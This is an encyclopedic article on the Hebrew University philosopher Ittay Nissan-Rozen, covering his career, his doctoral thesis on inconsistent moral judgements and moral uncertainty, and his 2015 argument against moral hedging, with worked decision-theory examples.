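# Ittay Nissan-Rozen: Career and Work in Decision Theory and Ethics

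## Career, posts and the basic concepts of the work

Ittay Nissan-Rozen is a professor of philosophy at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He works on decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses when the outcome is uncertain, and applies its tools to ethics. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty (being unsure which moral judgement or theory is true) cite him chiefly for one article, *Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen 2015). In it he argued against the proposal that a morally uncertain person should weigh each theory both by how likely it is to be true and by how much value it assigns to each available act. He gave a counterexample and traced the failure to the proposal's assumption that amounts of value can be meaningfully compared across moral theories. Defenders of the proposal also cite the article because they have to answer its objection.

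### Education and posts

According to his CV, *Ittay Nissan-Rozen*, Nissan-Rozen studied for his first degree at the Hebrew University from 2001 to 2003, in the combined programme in philosophy, political science and economics (PPE). The programme opened in the 1999/2000 academic year with classes of 30 students, when only a handful of universities besides Oxford had anything similar, according to the university's *History*. He stayed for a master's degree in the history, philosophy and sociology of science (2004–2007), jointly with the university's Center for Rationality.

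He then spent four years in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics (LSE) and submitted his doctoral thesis, *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, in June 2011. In it, Nissan-Rozen (2011) asked how a rational person should reason and choose when she finds that her moral judgements contradict one another. Richard Bradley and Alex Voorhoeve supervised the thesis, and Ralph Wedgwood and Krister Bykvist examined it. In the acknowledgements, Nissan-Rozen recalls Bradley telling him that supervision was the most influential part of academic work, and adds that Bradley was right.

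He returned to Jerusalem for a postdoctoral year (2011–2012) at the Edelstein Center, the university's centre for the history and philosophy of science. In 2012 the university appointed him lecturer in both the philosophy department and the PPE programme he had come from. That year he also won the Mark Blaug Prize in Philosophy and Economics for a paper on the use of lotteries, which the last main chapter of his thesis also discusses. He became senior lecturer in 2019, spent 2019–2020 as a visiting scholar at the University of Colorado, Boulder, and became professor in 2023.

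From 2021 to 2024 he headed the PPE programme, which by then admitted 80 to 90 students a year. The programme's page on the Hebrew University site, *The Program Office*, now lists Shiri Cohen as head, while his staff page, *Prof. Ittay Nissan-Rozen*, is out of date and still lists him. His CV also lists him as academic director of the S.H. Bergman Center for Philosophical Studies since 2021.

The university lists his interests as decision theory, formal epistemology (the use of logic and probability to study belief and evidence), formal ethics (the use of the same tools to study moral questions) and the philosophy of science. Their common theme is uncertainty and the role it plays, and should play, in everyday life, science and public policy. His three grants from the Israel Science Foundation suggest how his emphasis has shifted. The first (2013–2016) was for a Bayesian approach to moral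 reasoning, which treats confidence in moral claims as a kind of probability. The second (2018–2021) was for work on how attitudes to risk change. The third (2023–2027), by far the largest at 720,000 shekels, is for work on attitudes to risk when one person chooses for another.

### The 2018 workshop on ethics and uncertainty

In 2017–2018 Nissan-Rozen coordinated a year-long project on ethics and uncertainty at the Hebrew University's Centre for Moral and Political Philosophy. Its main event was a summer workshop for doctoral students. The centre offered up to six students a six-week stay in Jerusalem, from 6 May to 17 June 2018, according to its call for applications, *Ethics and Uncertainty*. The programme included a graduate class by the philosopher Brian Weatherson and a three-day conference in the middle of the stay. Elizabeth Harman, Johann Frick, Seth Lazar and Holly Smith were among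 the speakers who had agreed to come.

One of the students was Aron Vallinder, then writing a doctorate at the LSE under Bradley and Anna Mahtani. In the resulting thesis, *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) thanks Nissan-Rozen and Ryan Doody, the centre's postdoctoral fellow that year, for organising the workshop. Two of the three essays in the thesis address problems that Nissan-Rozen's thesis had touched on seven years earlier: whether confidence in moral claims must obey the laws of probability, and how a person who thinks in probabilities should revise conflicting moral judgements.

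### Descriptive and moral uncertainty

A doctor has to decide whether to operate on a patient who has refused the operation. She may be unsure whether the operation will work. This is descriptive uncertainty, or uncertainty about the non-moral facts, and a better scan would reduce it. She may also be unsure whether it is right to override the refusal. This is moral uncertainty, and it could remain even if she knew exactly what would follow from operating and from not operating.

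A doubt that sounds moral can turn out to be factual. Suppose the doctor hesitates to override the refusal only because she cannot tell whether the patient understood the question. Her uncertainty is descriptive, because she will know what to do once she finds out. For this reason, *Ethics and Uncertainty* (2018), the Centre for Moral and Political Philosophy's description of the year's project, reserves the term "moral uncertainty" for uncertainty about a moral issue that cannot be reduced to descriptive uncertainty.

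Philosophers often isolate moral uncertainty in their thought experiments without saying so. In the trolley case, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Abe knows for certain that one person will die if he turns the trolley and that five will die if he does not. He has no descriptive uncertainty, but many people who hear the story are still unsure what he should do.

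In his thesis, Nissan-Rozen treats being unsure about a moral judgement as the same type of attitude as being unsure whether it will rain tomorrow. He acknowledges that this commits him to cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Someone who thinks that a moral judgement expresses a feeling or a commitment will need a different account of the doctor's state of mind, and may doubt that the tools for handling uncertainty about rain apply to her.

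### Degrees of belief

Those tools are based on the idea that belief comes in degrees. A degree of belief, which many philosophers call a credence, measures how confident a person is in a claim on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). In Vallinder's example, it cannot both rain and snow tomorrow, so a person who believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain and to degree 0.1 that it will snow should believe to degree 0.4 that it will do one or the other.

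The rule behind the example is finite additivity, one of three that define a probability function $P$:

- No claim gets a degree below zero: $P(A) \geq 0$.
- The claim that something or other happens gets degree 1.
- If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, then $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$.

The Dutch book argument is a well-known answer to the question of why anyone's confidence should obey these rules. Suppose a person's degrees of confidence are 0.3 for rain, 0.1 for snow and 0.5 for "rain or snow", and she treats them as fair prices for bets. She will pay 50 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains or snows. She will also sell, for 30 pence, a ticket worth £1 if it rains and, for 10 pence, one worth £1 if it snows. She has now paid 50 pence and received 40. If it rains or snows, she collects £1 on the first ticket and pays £1 on one of the others. If it stays dry, no ticket pays. She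 loses 10 pence in either case.

Bets on moral claims are odder than bets on factual ones, since nobody can simply observe who won. Vallinder examined whether the betting argument and two other standard arguments carry over from factual to moral claims, and concluded that they largely do if cognitivism is true. The exception he stresses is the family of arguments that derive probabilities from a person's preferences between options. He found that, in the moral case, these arguments implausibly require that comparisons of value between moral theories are always possible, an assumption Nissan-Rozen had rejected in 2015. The view that degrees of confidence in moral judgements follow the rules of probability is called moral Bayesianism.

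A degree of belief in a moral judgement measures confidence in that judgement, not the amount of value at stake, though the two are easy to confuse. A comparative moral judgement is a judgement that one act is morally better than another, with no indication of how much better. A doctor may believe to degree 0.9 that operating is better than not operating and yet think that, if it is better, it is only slightly better.

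### Expected value and attitudes to risk

To choose under descriptive uncertainty, decision theorists usually combine degrees of belief with amounts of value. The expected value of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. In symbols, for an act $a$ and possible states of the world $s$,

$$EV(a) = \sum_s P(s)\, v(a,s),$$

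where $v(a,s)$ is the value of what happens if the agent does $a$ and the world is in state $s$. Suppose that an operation gives the patient ten more healthy years with probability 0.8 and kills him at once with probability 0.2, while without it he will live for exactly seven. If each year counts for one unit, the operation has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against 7 for leaving him alone. A person who maximises expected value operates.

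Many people would not, and they aren't necessarily mistaken. A risk attitude is how a person or theory values a gamble relative to the average value of its outcomes. A risk-neutral person values the operation at exactly eight years for certain. A risk-averse person values it at less and may prefer the safe seven, while a risk-seeking person values it at more.

The same choice can, however, have a different source. Suppose that the first five years count for one unit of value each and every later year for only 0.4, perhaps because the patient has a book to finish. The safe option is now worth 5 + 0.8 = 5.8, and the operation is worth 0.8 × (5 + 2) = 5.6. A patient who declines the operation is still maximising expected value, so he is neutral about gambling with value even though he is averse to gambling with years.

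The question that matters for ethics is whether a rational agent who cares about morality should be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking about moral value itself. The Centre for Moral and Political Philosophy put this question on the agenda for 2018. Suppose one rescue saves 100 people for certain, while another has a 0.5 probability of saving 200 and otherwise saves nobody. If every life counts the same, the two rescues have the same expected value. Someone who prefers the certain rescue only because the other is risky is risk-averse about moral value, and it is far from obvious whether that is prudent or mistaken.

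### Why a value scale has no natural unit or zero

So far the numbers for value have come from counting years or lives. Most moral theories have nothing so easy to count, but decision theorists can also derive numbers from a ranking. Nissan-Rozen explains in the thesis that, by the theorems of decision theory, if a person's comparative moral judgements are consistent in the right way, those judgements rank acts by expected value for some value function (a rule that gives each act or outcome a number for how good it is).

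The construction starts by assigning the values 0 and 1 to two outcomes, such as immediate death and ten more healthy years. To place seven healthy years on this scale, we find a gamble between death and ten years that the theory ranks equally with seven years for certain. If the chance of ten years in that gamble is 0.75, seven years gets the value 0.75. Every other outcome gets its value in the same way.

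The ranking did not require the numbers 0 and 1. If the starting numbers had been 32 and 212, seven years would have had the value 167, just as 75 degrees Celsius is 167 degrees Fahrenheit. An operation with a 0.8 chance of ten years has an expected value of 0.8 on the first scale and 176 on the second, higher than the safe seven years on both. In general, if $v$ represents a theory's ranking, so does $v' = kv + c$ for any positive number $k$ and any number $c$, because the expected value of every act changes in the same way and the order of the acts stays the same. The ranking does not determine $k$, which sets the unit, or $c$, which sets the zero.

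A moral theory can have its own reference points. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, might set zero at a life with equal amounts of suffering and pleasure. But that point depends on the content of utilitarianism, and a theory based on rights or promises may have no equivalent.

The construction also makes the theory risk-neutral about value by definition, because the values it derives from gambles already include any aversion to risk in the theory. Asking whether morality should be cautious with moral value therefore requires another measure of value, such as the number of lives in the rescue case.

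The missing unit causes a problem only when two theories have to be weighed against each other. Suppose the doctor has 0.6 confidence in a theory that puts the patient's welfare first and scores operating 10 units above not operating, and 0.4 confidence in a theory that puts the patient's refusal first and scores not operating 10 units above operating. Multiplying confidence by the difference in value gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 in favour of operating and 0.4 × 10 = 4 against, so she operates. If every number in the second theory is doubled, that theory still ranks acts and gambles the same way, but the weights are now 6 and 8, so she does not operate. Adding a constant to one theory's numbers would not affect the decision, because it would raise both acts equally. To get a definite answer, the doctor needs an inter-theoretical comparison, a fact about how much value on one theory equals a given amount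 on the other. Nissan-Rozen argued that such comparisons are meaningless.

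## The doctoral thesis and how moral uncertainty entered the work

He held that position in 2015. His 2011 thesis starts from a more ordinary problem, that of a person who finds that her moral judgements contradict one another and does not know which to give up.

Suppose an official can fund one of seven schooling programmes. The first sends 400 children to school, half of them girls, and 390 of the children will go on to university. Each later programme reaches a few more children, but fewer of them go on to university and a smaller share are girls. The seventh reaches 500 children, of whom only one in five is a girl and none will go to university. The official prefers each programme to the next one on the list, because fifteen or so extra children seem too few to matter. But she prefers the last programme to the first because it reaches a hundred more children, so her preferences form a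 cycle. Nissan-Rozen modelled the example on psychological experiments in which many people ranked options in this way.

### The two demands

The thesis assumes two demands on moral thinking and asks whether anyone can meet both.

Nissan-Rozen takes the rationality demand from the economist John Harsanyi. It requires moral judgements to obey the consistency rules of decision theory. The most important rule here is transitivity, which means that if one act is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. He treats consistency as a moral duty as well as a rule of reason.

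The motivational demand is that a moral theory consist of judgements a person is willing to act on. It comes from the philosopher William Frankena's remark that "Morality is made for man, not man for morality". Frankena meant that morality should not require people to sacrifice too much of their own good, but Nissan-Rozen uses the remark to mean that it should not require them to act against their own moral judgement. To exclude self-interest, he considers an ideal moral agent, who wants only to do the right thing. He argues that such a person will act on a judgement only if she thinks it more likely true than false.

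Rationality constrains the whole set of a person's judgements, while motivation depends on each judgement separately, and so the demands can clash. Suppose the official has narrowed her choice to three acts and gives a probability of 1/3 to each of these rankings:

- *a* is best, then *b*, then *c*.
- *c* is best, then *a*, then *b*.
- *b* is best, then *c*, then *a*.

None of these rankings is circular, and she is certain that the true one isn't either. But *a* ranks above *b* in two of the three, *b* above *c* in two, and *c* above *a* in two. If she acts on every judgement that she believes to degree 2/3, her choices will be circular, and she can avoid this only by acting against a judgement that she thinks is twice as likely to be true as false.

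This is a version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Someone can be nearly sure that any given ticket in a lottery will lose, and also certain that one of them will win. Philosophers who think in degrees of belief usually reply that nobody has to accept any of these claims outright. The official can't give that reply, because she cannot choose an act to degree 2/3.

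### From contradiction to uncertainty

Nissan-Rozen describes her as uncertain, not simply inconsistent, because the official knows she must give up one of her judgements but does not know which. After she gives one up, her confidence that it was the right one can be high or low.

Degrees of belief also help to describe people who hear a good moral argument and do not change their minds. Peter Singer's well-known case for aid to the poor involves three claims that cannot all be true: a passer-by must save a drowning child even if it ruins his shoes, a wealthy person need not give the price of the shoes to save a distant child, and there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. A person can still consistently believe each claim to degree 0.6.

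The thesis uses these degrees of belief in the method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit. Critics had complained that the method amounts to "think it over", since it includes no rule for deciding what to give up. Nissan-Rozen proposed that such a rule could be based on degrees of belief. The philosopher Norman Daniels had suggested this in 1979 but had not worked it out.

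### Lewis's argument against Desire as Belief

One obstacle was an argument that the philosopher David Lewis had published in 1988 and extended in 1996. Lewis was defending a view associated with David Hume, on which beliefs help people to get what they want but do not determine what they want. His target was the Desire as Belief thesis, the claim that wanting something to a degree is believing to that degree that it is good. If $A^*$ stands for "A is good" and $u(A)$ for how much a person wants $A$, the thesis is that

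$$u(A) = P(A^*).$$

Lewis also assumed that a change in how likely a person thinks $A$ is does not, by itself, change how much she wants it. She should therefore want $A$ equally before and after learning that it is true, which requires $P(A^*) = P(A^* \mid A)$. This equality must also hold whatever else she learns.

The equality $P(A^* \mid A) = P(A^*)$ can fail when someone learns something new. Let $A$ be "the surgeon operates" and $A^*$ be "operating is good", and suppose a colleague gives a probability of 1/4 to each combination of the two being true or false. Both sides of the equation are then 1/2. If the colleague learns that $A$ and $A^*$ are not both true, three combinations remain, each with probability 1/3, so $P(A^*)$ is 1/3 while $P(A^* \mid A)$ is 0. The equality is guaranteed to survive new information only if the person was already certain about $A$ or about its goodness.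 Philosophers call this a triviality result because the thesis holds only in cases too simple to be of interest.

If beliefs about goodness can never govern desires, the official's moral beliefs cannot correct her preferences. Nissan-Rozen reviewed the published replies to Lewis and judged that they all block his argument but that none helps the official. Huw Price, for example, had proposed that desire for $A$ should match confidence that $A$ is good *given that A is true*. This is consistent, but it can be restated without mentioning belief, so it puts no new limit on what she may want. Lewis had held that Price's proposal is equivalent to another thesis, Desire by Necessity. Nissan-Rozen later published a triviality result for that thesis in *Synthese*.

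### Comparisons without amounts

The replies to Lewis, like the literature on how to act under moral uncertainty, also assume that a morally uncertain person is unsure which of several sets of numbers gives the true value of her options. Ted Lockhart had proposed in a 2000 book that she should choose the act with the highest expected moral rightness, averaged over the theories she finds credible.

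Nissan-Rozen objected in the thesis that the official has no such numbers. She may be sure that saving a life is better than slightly improving one, but have no idea how much better. She also cannot derive the numbers from her ranking, because the ranking is circular and no value function fits it. Without these numbers, the question of how to compare amounts between theories does not arise.

His second objection was that Lockhart's procedure always starts with degrees of belief in general theories and works down to the case at hand. People often reason the other way, rejecting a theory because it gives the wrong answer in a case they feel sure about, and the procedure doesn't allow for this.

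He concluded that an account for people like the official should use only degrees of belief in comparative moral judgements. This conclusion has limits, because he also wrote that someone who can reason about how much is at stake ought to do so. His example was someone who is almost sure that an abortion is permissible, but who thinks that if it is wrong, it is very wrong.

### The model and its two constraints

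Chapter 3 puts this in mathematical form. It has almost the same title as a 2010 working paper, *Can an Irrational Moral Agent Reason Himself to Rationality?*, whose subtitle refers to the triviality result in chapter 4.

The model extends the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent has a degree of belief $p(s)$ in each state $s$. Nissan-Rozen adds a second set of degrees of belief, $q$, about which of two acts or outcomes is morally better. Two constraints connect $q$ with the rest of the model.

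Under the likelihood of betterness constraint, the agent prefers $a_i$ to $a_j$ exactly when she thinks $a_i$ is more likely to be the better of the two, and is indifferent exactly when she thinks both are equally likely to be better. Nissan-Rozen regards this as a precise version of the motivational demand, not as a principle of rationality.

The expectation of betterness constraint, which he does regard as a principle of rationality, takes her from outcomes to acts:

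$$q(a_i > a_j) = \frac{\sum_s p(s)\, q\big(a_i(s) > a_j(s)\big)}{\sum_s p(s)}.$$

Both sums include only the states in which the two acts have different outcomes, so her confidence that one act is better is her average confidence, across those states, that its outcome is better.

One of the thesis's examples shows how the constraints work together. Whatever the agent does, one of three villages will be lost: A, with 100 inhabitants, B, with 200, or C, with 400. She is certain that losing A is better than losing B and that losing B is better than losing C. Her three options lead to these losses:

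| | State 1 (probability 4/9) | State 2 (3/9) | State 3 (2/9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | B | B | B |
| Act 2 | A | C | C |
| Act 3 | B | A | C |

Act 1 has a better outcome than Act 2 in states 2 and 3, so she believes to degree 5/9 that it is better. Acts 2 and 3 differ only in states 1 and 2, and Act 2 does better in state 1, which gives it 4/9 out of 7/9, or 4/7. Acts 3 and 1 differ only in states 2 and 3, and Act 3 does better in state 2, which gives it 3/5. She therefore prefers Act 1 to Act 2, Act 2 to Act 3 and Act 3 to Act 1, although she has no doubts about the outcomes.

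The circle arises because the constraints depend only on how often an act does better, not on how much better it does. Expected deaths are 200 for Act 1, about 267 for Act 2 and about 211 for Act 3, so ranking the acts by expected deaths produces no circle. In the thesis's story, the agent hesitates to rely on these numbers because other things, such as the villagers' ages, also seem to matter, and she cannot see how to weigh them.

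### The triviality result

Nissan-Rozen had hoped to show that a person in this position could always reason her way out by adjusting her degrees of belief. He calls what he found instead "a story of failure". The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences obey Savage's axioms, that her value function does not depend on the probabilities of the states, and, for simplicity, that no two acts are exactly equally good. The two constraints then hold if and only if, for every three outcomes with $A$ preferred to $B$ and $B$ to $C$,

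$$q(A > C) = q(A > B) + q(B > C) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In the village case the left side is 1 and the right side is 1½. The agent can fix this by lowering her confidence in the two smaller steps, from A to B and from B to C, to 3/4 each. She then prefers Act 3 to Act 1 and Act 1 to Act 2, so her preferences are no longer circular. But this requires her to be less than certain that losing 100 people is better than losing 200.

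The problem gets worse as she considers more outcomes. If she imagines a fourth outcome in which all 700 villagers die, and thinks it worse than losing C, she must give up her certainty that losing 100 people is better than losing 400 to satisfy the equation. With $n$ outcomes ranked from best to worst, her degrees of belief that each is better than the next cannot all exceed $n/(2(n-1))$. This limit is 3/4 for three outcomes, 2/3 for four and 0.55 for eleven, and it approaches 1/2 as $n$ grows.

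The proof shows why. If both constraints hold, $q(A > B) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ equals the difference in value between $A$ and $B$ on some value function. Differences in value add up along a ranking, but confidence cannot exceed 1. This is a strong reason to doubt the constraints, because they reintroduce the amounts of value that the thesis had set aside, now as degrees of belief, and prevent the agent from being certain that one thing is slightly better than another.

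Nissan-Rozen concludes that, in the limit, the agent must be morally indifferent between all options except the very best and the very worst. But the equation allows a milder result. If outcomes are spread evenly along the scale, she can still prefer every better outcome to every worse one, though she will be barely more confident than not that an outcome is better than the one just below it, and certain only that the best is better than the worst. Few people would accept that as the goal of moral reflection either.

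He considers several ways out, and each has a price.

- She could deny that moral confidence follows the rules of probability. He has some sympathy for this, since nobody ever settles a bet on a moral claim. But he suspects that a similar result will hold for any measure of confidence with a top and a bottom.
- She could leave some pairs of acts unranked. If she then has to choose between them, morality gives her no guidance, which for practical purposes is indifference.
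- She could drop the expectation constraint. Without a replacement, she may be almost sure that $A$ is better than $B$ and also almost sure that a 99% chance of $B$ is better than a 99% chance of $A$.
- She could treat moral judgements as desires or plans instead of beliefs. She then needs a method for reasoning her way out of inconsistent desires, and he knew of no satisfactory one. If she forms beliefs about which revision would be correct, the problem returns.

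The remaining options are to give up the motivational demand or transitivity. Without the motivational demand, a complete moral theory (one with a verdict on every possible choice) will sometimes require even an ideal moral agent to do what she believes is probably wrong. Giving up transitivity makes the theory contradict itself. Nissan-Rozen could accept neither result in a complete theory, but he thought it reasonable to give up transitivity for a single decision, because the circle may not involve any of the available acts.

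### Lotteries

Sometimes it does involve them, and chapter 5, which shares its subject with the prize-winning paper of 2012, is about what to do then.

The philosopher John Broome had already defended lotteries as fair. He held that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that when a good cannot be divided, giving people proportional chances of getting it is second best. Nissan-Rozen objected that this requires a common scale for the strength of claims. He imagined three patients who need the same kidney. The first is a better candidate than the second, and the second is a better candidate than the third. But the third needs a kidney only because he recently donated one to the first, so the third should get it over the first. No common scale fits all three judgements, even though each seems easy to make on its own.

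His own proposal is that the agent should never choose an option if she believes that another available option is more likely than not to be better. In a circle, every definite act breaks this rule, but some lottery always satisfies it. In the village case, that lottery gives each act a 1/3 chance. Compared with Act 1, it has a 7/27 chance of a better outcome and the same chance of a worse one. The two chances are also equal when it is compared with Act 2 or Act 3.

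The thesis also gives a general formula for the chances, but for the village case it yields 31.5%, 44% and 24.5% instead of a third each. The mismatch arises because the formula uses degrees of belief that have already been divided by the probability of the states where two acts differ. Without that division, the formula gives the right chances, so the error does not undermine the claim that a suitable lottery exists.

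Nissan-Rozen claims only that such a lottery is the right choice, and leaves open whether it is also the fair one. His account and Broome's part ways in three kinds of case:

- Two patients are alike in every relevant respect. Broome's account requires a lottery, while Nissan-Rozen's merely permits one. He admits that this looks like a weakness.
- One patient has a slightly better chance of a successful operation. Broome's account must favour a lottery if the difference is small enough, and over many such decisions that policy costs lives. Nissan-Rozen's gives the kidney to the better candidate.
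- Three patients form a circle, and seven others rank below all three on every criterion. If Broome's account recommends a lottery, all ten get a chance. Nissan-Rozen's lottery includes only the three.

The last two cases favour his account, but it faces a harder problem after the draw. If the lottery picks Act 1, the agent still believes to degree 3/5 that Act 3 is better, and the reasoning that led her to use the lottery now seems to imply that she should ignore the result.

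Nissan-Rozen put the second half of the thesis's title in brackets because he thought he had explained what "doing the best one can" means, but not how to do better. The conclusion sets out doing the best one can as a procedure. A person who is unsure which act is better should first see whether she can assign amounts of value to her options under each moral claim she finds credible, and compare those amounts. If she can, she should maximise expected moral value. Otherwise, she should follow the rule about likelihood, re-examine her evidence if she finds a circle, and draw lots if the circle remains.

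The first branch of this procedure is moral hedging, which Nissan-Rozen rejected four years later.

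## The argument against moral hedging

Nissan-Rozen set out his objections in *Against Moral Hedging*, published in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* in 2015. He gave a case in which hedging goes wrong even if comparisons of value across theories make sense, and then argued that such comparisons don't make sense.

### Strong and weak hedging

In its strong form, the thesis he attacks is that a rational agent who wants to do what is morally right ought to maximise expected moral value. If $P(T)$ is her degree of belief in theory $T$, and $v_T(a)$ is the value of act $a$ according to $T$, she should choose the act with the highest

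$$\sum_T P(T)\, v_T(a).$$

The weak form requires only that amounts of value count in some way. A weak hedger may use a different formula, but she can't always choose based only on which theory is most likely to be true.

Andrew Sepielli's example of eating meat shows why the weak form is appealing. Someone may think that eating meat is probably permissible and makes life slightly better, but that it might be a grave wrong. If only likelihood counts, she should order the meat. But if the amounts of value at stake also count, the small chance of a grave wrong can outweigh the more likely small benefit, and she should order the vegetables.

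### Two meanings of "moral value"

Hedgers need numbers that they can compare across theories, and there are two things such numbers could mean.

The numbers a moral theory assigns to acts may only represent how the theory ranks acts and gambles. On this reading, which Nissan-Rozen favours, the scale has no natural unit, so comparing amounts across theories is pointless.

Alternatively, moral value may be a quantity that outcomes have independently of any gambles, much as a rescue saves a certain number of lives. Comparisons between theories might then make sense. But a theory's attitude to risk would be separate from the values it assigns, since two theories could agree on the value of every outcome and still disagree about a gamble between those outcomes. The counter-example is aimed at hedgers who take this second view.

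### Bob's choice

Bob is equally confident in two moral theories, T1 and T2. He also gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two states of the world, whichever theory is true. There are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and the theories value them as follows:

| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A with probability *p*, otherwise B | *p*² | 1 − *p* |

T2 is risk-neutral because it assigns the gamble the average value of its outcomes. T1 is risk-averse because it assigns an even chance of A or B a value of 0.25, which is below the average of 0.5.

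Bob can choose act *c*, which gives C for certain, or act *l*, which gives A in one state and B in the other. Suppose he compares them one theory at a time. On T1, *c* is worth 0.3 and *l* 0.25, and on T2, *c* is worth 0.6 and *l* 0.5. Both theories rank *c* higher, so Bob is certain that *c* is morally better.

Now suppose he compares them one state at a time. In the first state he would get A from *l* and C from *c*. The expected moral value of A is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and that of C is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45, so a hedger prefers A. In the other state he would get B from *l*, which also has an expected moral value of 0.5, against 0.45 for C. Hedging therefore favours the result of *l* in both states.

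Weak hedging is enough to produce the conflict. In the first state, A beats C by 0.7 on T1, and C beats A by 0.6 on T2. The theories are equally likely, so if the larger difference breaks the tie, Bob should prefer A to C. In the other state, B beats C by 0.4 on T2 and loses to it by 0.3 on T1, so he should prefer B to C.

Some weak hedgers avoid the conflict with these particular numbers. One who is cautious about moral risk might average the square roots of the values and so prefer C to either A or B (0.66 to 0.5). But she faces the same conflict if both theories are more risk-averse than she is. If each valued an even chance of A or B at 0.125, and C at 0.2, both would rank *c* above *l*, while her own method would still favour A and B over C (0.5 to 0.45). Nissan-Rozen therefore presents the case as a problem for a large family of rules, not only for expected value.

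### The trilemma

Each way of comparing the acts relies on a dominance principle. Dominance across theories tells Bob to prefer an act if every theory he finds credible ranks it higher. Dominance across states tells him to prefer an act if he would prefer its outcome in every possible state. He can't obey both principles and also hedge, so he must give up one of three things:

- If he gives up dominance across theories, he can choose *l*, but he will be doing what he is certain is morally worse.
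- If he gives up dominance across states, he can choose *c*, but as soon as he learns the state, whichever it is, he will wish he had chosen *l*.
- If he gives up hedging, he can keep both principles.

Nissan-Rozen gives up hedging. Bob then can't compare how much better or worse an outcome is on each theory. In the first state, he knows only that A is better than C on one theory and worse on the other, and that the two theories are equally likely. The same is true of B and C in the other state. Bob therefore has no reason to prefer *l* in either state, and he can choose *c*, which both theories rank higher.

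The case also counts against the thesis's expectation of betterness constraint, which tried to avoid amounts by using only comparative moral judgements. Under this constraint, Bob's confidence that *c* is better than *l* would be the average, across states, of his confidence that C is the better outcome. That average is 0.5, but he should be certain because both theories rank *c* higher.

A hedger might object that the example involves uncertainty about the facts, while hedging is a rule for moral uncertainty. Nissan-Rozen replies that nearly every real choice involves some uncertainty about the facts, so a rule that applied only without it would be of little use. Restricting the rule wouldn't help anyway, because the state-by-state argument uses hedging only to compare A with C and B with C, and neither comparison involves any doubt about the facts.

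### Can a hedger simply choose *l*?

A bolder hedger could accept the first horn by averaging over every combination of theory and state, choosing *l*, and denying that dominance across theories matters. Dietrich and Jabarian's *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (2021) gives the most useful account of this option. Its distinctions closely fit Bob's case, although it does not discuss him and cites Nissan-Rozen only in a footnote about another dispute.

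They point out that "maximise expected value" has several meanings when a person is unsure about both morality and the facts. The usual one, which they call Standard Expectationalism, averages the value each theory assigns to the whole act, including any penalty for risk. It gives *c* a value of 0.45 and *l* a value of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375, so Bob chooses *c* and violates dominance across states.

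Ex-Post Expectationalism averages the values of final outcomes instead:

$$\sum_T \sum_s P(T)\,P(s)\, v_T(a(s)),$$

where $a(s)$ is the outcome of act $a$ in state $s$. Act *l* leads to a value of 1 in two of the four equally likely combinations and 0 in the other two, so it scores 0.5. Act *c* still scores 0.45, and Bob chooses *l*.

This reply is consistent, but it has a serious drawback. Suppose Bob becomes certain that T1 is true. The ex-post formula now assigns 0.5 to *l* and 0.3 to *c*, so it recommends *l*, even though T1 ranks *c* higher and he has no moral doubt. The formula ignores every theory's attitude to risk, however confident the agent is in that theory. A hedger who wants to respect the moral theories she believes in should not accept a formula that does this.

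Ex-Ante Expectationalism avoids the conflict in a subtler way. It starts from the overall chances of ending up with each amount of value, whether the uncertainty is moral or factual, and applies each theory's risk attitude to those chances. For Bob, *l* is an even chance of 1 or 0, which T1 values at 0.25 and T2 at 0.5, so *l* scores 0.375. Choosing A or B for certain gives him the same chances, so each also scores 0.375. C is an even chance of 0.3 or 0.6, which T2 values at 0.45 and T1 at something above 0.3, so it scores more than 0.375. Bob therefore prefers C in each state and *c* overall, and these preferences are consistent.

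It returns if C is slightly worse. Let C be worth 0.26 on T1 and 0.51 on T2, so both theories still rank *c* above *l*. Suppose also that T1 values any even gamble at its worse outcome plus a quarter of the gap to the better one, as it does with A and B. The ex-ante score of C is then about 0.35, and Bob prefers *l*, contrary to both theories.

Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all these methods agree if and only if the agent is certain that value is risk-neutral, meaning that the value of a gamble is always the average value of its outcomes. Bob's case illustrates the theorem. If T1's numbers had come from its ranking of gambles, C would have the value of the gamble that T1 ranks equally with it. That gamble has *p*² = 0.3, so C's value would be *p*, or about 0.55. C would then have a higher value than *l* on both theories (0.55 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.5) and a higher value than A and B in each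 state (0.57 to 0.5).

This repair is open to Nissan-Rozen's other objection. Bob obtained the 0.55 by setting A at 1 and B at 0, and nothing makes a unit on that scale equal to a unit on T2's scale. The hedger seems to have to choose between amounts that produce the conflict and numbers she cannot compare.

The hedger can still hold that moral value is a real quantity, comparable across theories, and that every correct theory is risk-neutral about it. The example does not refute this view, so to prove that inter-theoretical comparisons are meaningless, Nissan-Rozen also needs his claim that value merely represents a ranking. But the hedger would have to be certain of her view, and Dietrich and Jabarian doubt that many people, if any, are. A person with even a little confidence in a theory like T1 still has to decide which kind of average to take.

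### The case for hedging

Tarsney's (2017) *Rationality and Moral Risk* suggests a reason to accept these drawbacks. It describes hedging as weighing the reasons each theory provides by both their strength and the theory's likelihood. Tarsney defends the moderate claim that hedging is sometimes rational, arguing that what is rational for an agent depends on her beliefs about the objective value of her options. This is a natural reason to care about how much value options have, as well as how they rank. It also counts against choosing *l*, since Bob is certain that *l* is the worse act.

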